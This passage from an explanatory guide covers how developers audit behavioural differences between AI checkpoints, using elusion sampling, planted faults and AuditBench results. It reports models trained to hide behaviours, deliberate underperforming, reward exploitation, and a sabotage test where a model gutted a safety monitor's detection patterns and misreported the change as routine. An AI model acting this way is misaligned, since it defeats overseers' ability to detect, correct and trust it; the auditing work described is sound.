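Records from past reviews can improve the division by showing how many serious findings came from the lowest-ranked places in a queue. Suppose that over ten checkpoints the expected-loss queue produced 40 serious findings from 300 places (13%), and the unusual queue produced nine from 90 (10%). If only two of the 40 came from the lowest ten places at each checkpoint, those 100 places had a rate of 2%, and some of them would be better used in the unusual queue, even though its overall rate is lower.

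### Sampling the discarded differences

Nobody reads the other 2,940 differences, so the developer doesn't know how many serious ones are among them. Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find the documents they must hand over in a court case, because they can't read every document. To estimate what the software missed, they use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones.

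US courts have ordered this test. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a 2018 case, City of Rockford, in which the parties had relied on keyword searches and the court found that reviewing a random sample was a reasonable and proportionate burden. FindLaw quotes a 2023 order that required the company Deal Genius to sample the documents its search terms hadn't matched.

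The same sample of discarded documents can imply very different levels of recall, depending on how many relevant documents reviewers have already found. ACEDS, a professional association for people who do technology-assisted review (TAR), gives an example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. The software discards 100,000 documents, and reviewers find five relevant ones in a sample of 383, which implies that the software missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the reviewers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had found only 4,000.

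The size of the sample should depend on the recall the developer wants to demonstrate. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399, which estimate the share of relevant documents among the discards to within two percentage points. That can be far too coarse when relevant documents are rare. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even samples of 2,400 give only a rough estimate of recall, so they may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the review succeeded.

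Serious differences between checkpoints are probably much rarer than relevant documents. Suppose the developer audits 100 of the 2,940 discards and finds nothing serious. By the rule for clean tests, at 95% confidence, up to 3% of the discards could still be serious, or about 88 differences. If the reviewers had found seven serious differences in the main queue, recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. If the audit instead found one serious difference, the estimate would be about 29 among the discards, with a range from one to about 160.

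Larger audits soon become impractical. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three missed differences, a reviewer would have to read about 1,860 of the 2,940 discarded differences. Even an audit of 100 takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each, compared with ten hours for the main review. Pooling the six random places from each checkpoint's review takes less time per checkpoint and gives about 100 readings over 17 checkpoints. The pooled result describes the average over those checkpoints and is useful only if the triage rules stay much the same.

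Auditors can also miss serious differences. One problem ACEDS lists is bias in reviewers who know that every document they see was originally judged irrelevant. A developer can avoid this by mixing the audit sample into the main queue without labels. If auditors recognise only 80% of serious differences, the upper limit of 88 rises to 110.

Another approach estimates what is missing from the overlap between searches. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. In its simplest form:

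number still unseen ≈ (number found exactly once)² / (2 × number found exactly twice)

Suppose several ranking methods each pick differences for review, and reviewers confirm that six serious ones were picked by only one method and three by exactly two. Squaring the first count and dividing by twice the second gives 36 / 6, an estimate of six more serious differences that no method picked. In simulations with documents, a cautious version of this approach reached about the same recall as earlier stopping rules with less reading. For checkpoints, the estimate will be too low if every method almost always misses certain changes.

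Finding a serious change in an audit of the discards is useful even if the audit's estimate is imprecise, because it shows what kind of change the triage misses. The developer can then search the other discards for similar changes and correct the rule that dropped them.

### Planting a known change

Serious differences are rare, so a random sample contains few of them, but a developer can create some deliberately. It trains a copy of the new checkpoint, which is never released to users, to have a known fault. It then runs the usual comparison and triage on the copy and records whether the comparison detects the fault and whether triage sends it to human review.

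Suppose the developer does this with 20 different faults. The comparison tool reports 18, of which 17 pass the statistical test, 12 reach a reviewer and 11 are recognised as serious. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, though with so few trials the true figure could be from 36% to 81%. Five of the nine failures happened at the ranking stage, so improving the ranking would help more than improving the comparison tool.

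An easier version adds written descriptions of known serious differences, with examples, to the queue. This tests the ranking and the reviewers, but not whether the software would have detected those differences.

Estimated recall depends heavily on what the developer plants. Pope and colleagues' pipeline identified the planted persona in every run, while Kempf and colleagues never found the Gemma model's assumption about the user. A developer who tested only one of these would estimate recall at either 100% or zero.

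*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such tests. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and each trained not to confess. An investigating agent could question a model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

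The success rate depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviours as on the tools. Some models learned a behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it, and the training against confession was either weaker or stronger. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models taught with documents and trained less strongly against confession, and 22.2% for models taught with conversations and trained more strongly. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a recall figure doesn't carry over even to the same fault planted in a different way.

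The agent also found different faults with different tools. With summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. This is another reason to reserve places in the queue for each method. In some runs, the agent misread the evidence it had. When a model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy, even though the summaries described it directly.

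Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two 2025 studies in which people did the searching. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective that made a model exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, testers who could only exchange messages with the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model, while a fault that arises from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained also made no attempt to hide. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so the auditor had good reason to expect sabotage, whereas an auditor in a real audit would expect to find none.

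A developer could make the test harder by planting faults with ordinary-looking data. The datasets from Ye and colleagues are public, and a later release extends them from eight behaviours to 18. Such data often change several behaviours at once, so a planted fault should count as caught only if a reviewer sees that fault and not just a side effect. Even then, the developer learns little about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

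### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs examples to see what a change means and frequencies to see how much it matters. Madras and colleagues distinguish a failure case, which is a single bad reply, from a failure mode, which is a pattern that predicts when bad replies will occur. A striking example proves only the first. Here is what a reviewer might receive for D:

| | Difference D |
|---|---|
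| Change | Gives reckless advice on money |
| Where it happens | Questions about money, 2% of traffic |
| How often | 6 of 200 replies, compared with 0 of 200 from the old version |
| Likely range for the new version | 1% to 6% |
| Examples | All six replies, each next to the old version's reply to the same prompt, plus three ordinary pairs chosen at random |
| Possible cause | Users may have given higher ratings to confident advice (untested) |
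| Not yet checked | Advice about medicines and legal disputes |

The old version's reply helps the reviewer see whether a bad answer is new. The ordinary pairs keep the reviewer from assuming that all replies about money are reckless. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes Google DeepMind's comparison agents, which have to report both what differs and exactly when the difference appears. The second part deserves extra checking because the agents were worse at it.

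Any stated cause of a behaviour change should be labelled as a guess. Machine-learning researchers did little better than chance when Ye and colleagues asked them to predict how a dataset would change a model, and working backwards from a behaviour to the data is unlikely to be easier. A confident explanation could also stop the reviewer from looking for another.

For agents, the examples have to include actions as well as words. In one of the sabotage tests, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to recognise deception and self-preservation. It reported only that it had simplified the monitor to avoid running out of memory, so a reviewer who read just the final message would have thought the repair was routine.

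### Accept, investigate, retrain or block

A developer can respond to a finding by accepting the change, investigating it further, retraining the model or blocking the release. Developers have published examples of each, but they say much more about particular findings than about how they chose which ones to read.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example of accepting a regression. Anthropic released the model despite its weaker resistance to prompt injection, noting that added safeguards closed the gap in practice. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards stay in place, so the developer needs to record that condition. The same document reports hints that the model could tell when it was being tested and thought about how its answers would be graded. The effects on behaviour seemed modest, and Anthropic called them "trends worth watching".

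The goblin case shows the harm in stopping an investigation too early, though the later inquiry gave OpenAI researchers new tools for tracing odd behaviour to its source.

Retraining can remove one fault and create another. Opus 4.8 was more honest when trained without its predecessor's business-skills material, but the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* also notes some regression in computer use. A retrained model is a new checkpoint, so it needs its own comparison and review.

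Blocking a release is the hardest response because it sets a reviewer's judgement against the release schedule. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. It later committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence, which is one of the few published rules for this step. Such a rule works best if the developer decides before the review which findings would block a release, because good user metrics can make any concern seem minor afterwards.

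In the running example, the developer could accept the tables and record their new level, and accept the shorter replies once it had restored the missing warnings. It would put the pet word on a watch list. For the reckless money advice, it should test other subjects and probably retrain the model. It could block the release if the rise in agreement with false claims also appears with users in a crisis. For F, a person should first read the reply. If it contains usable instructions for serious harm, the developer should delay the release until it knows whether the model fails once in 10,000 tries or every time someone asks in a particular way.
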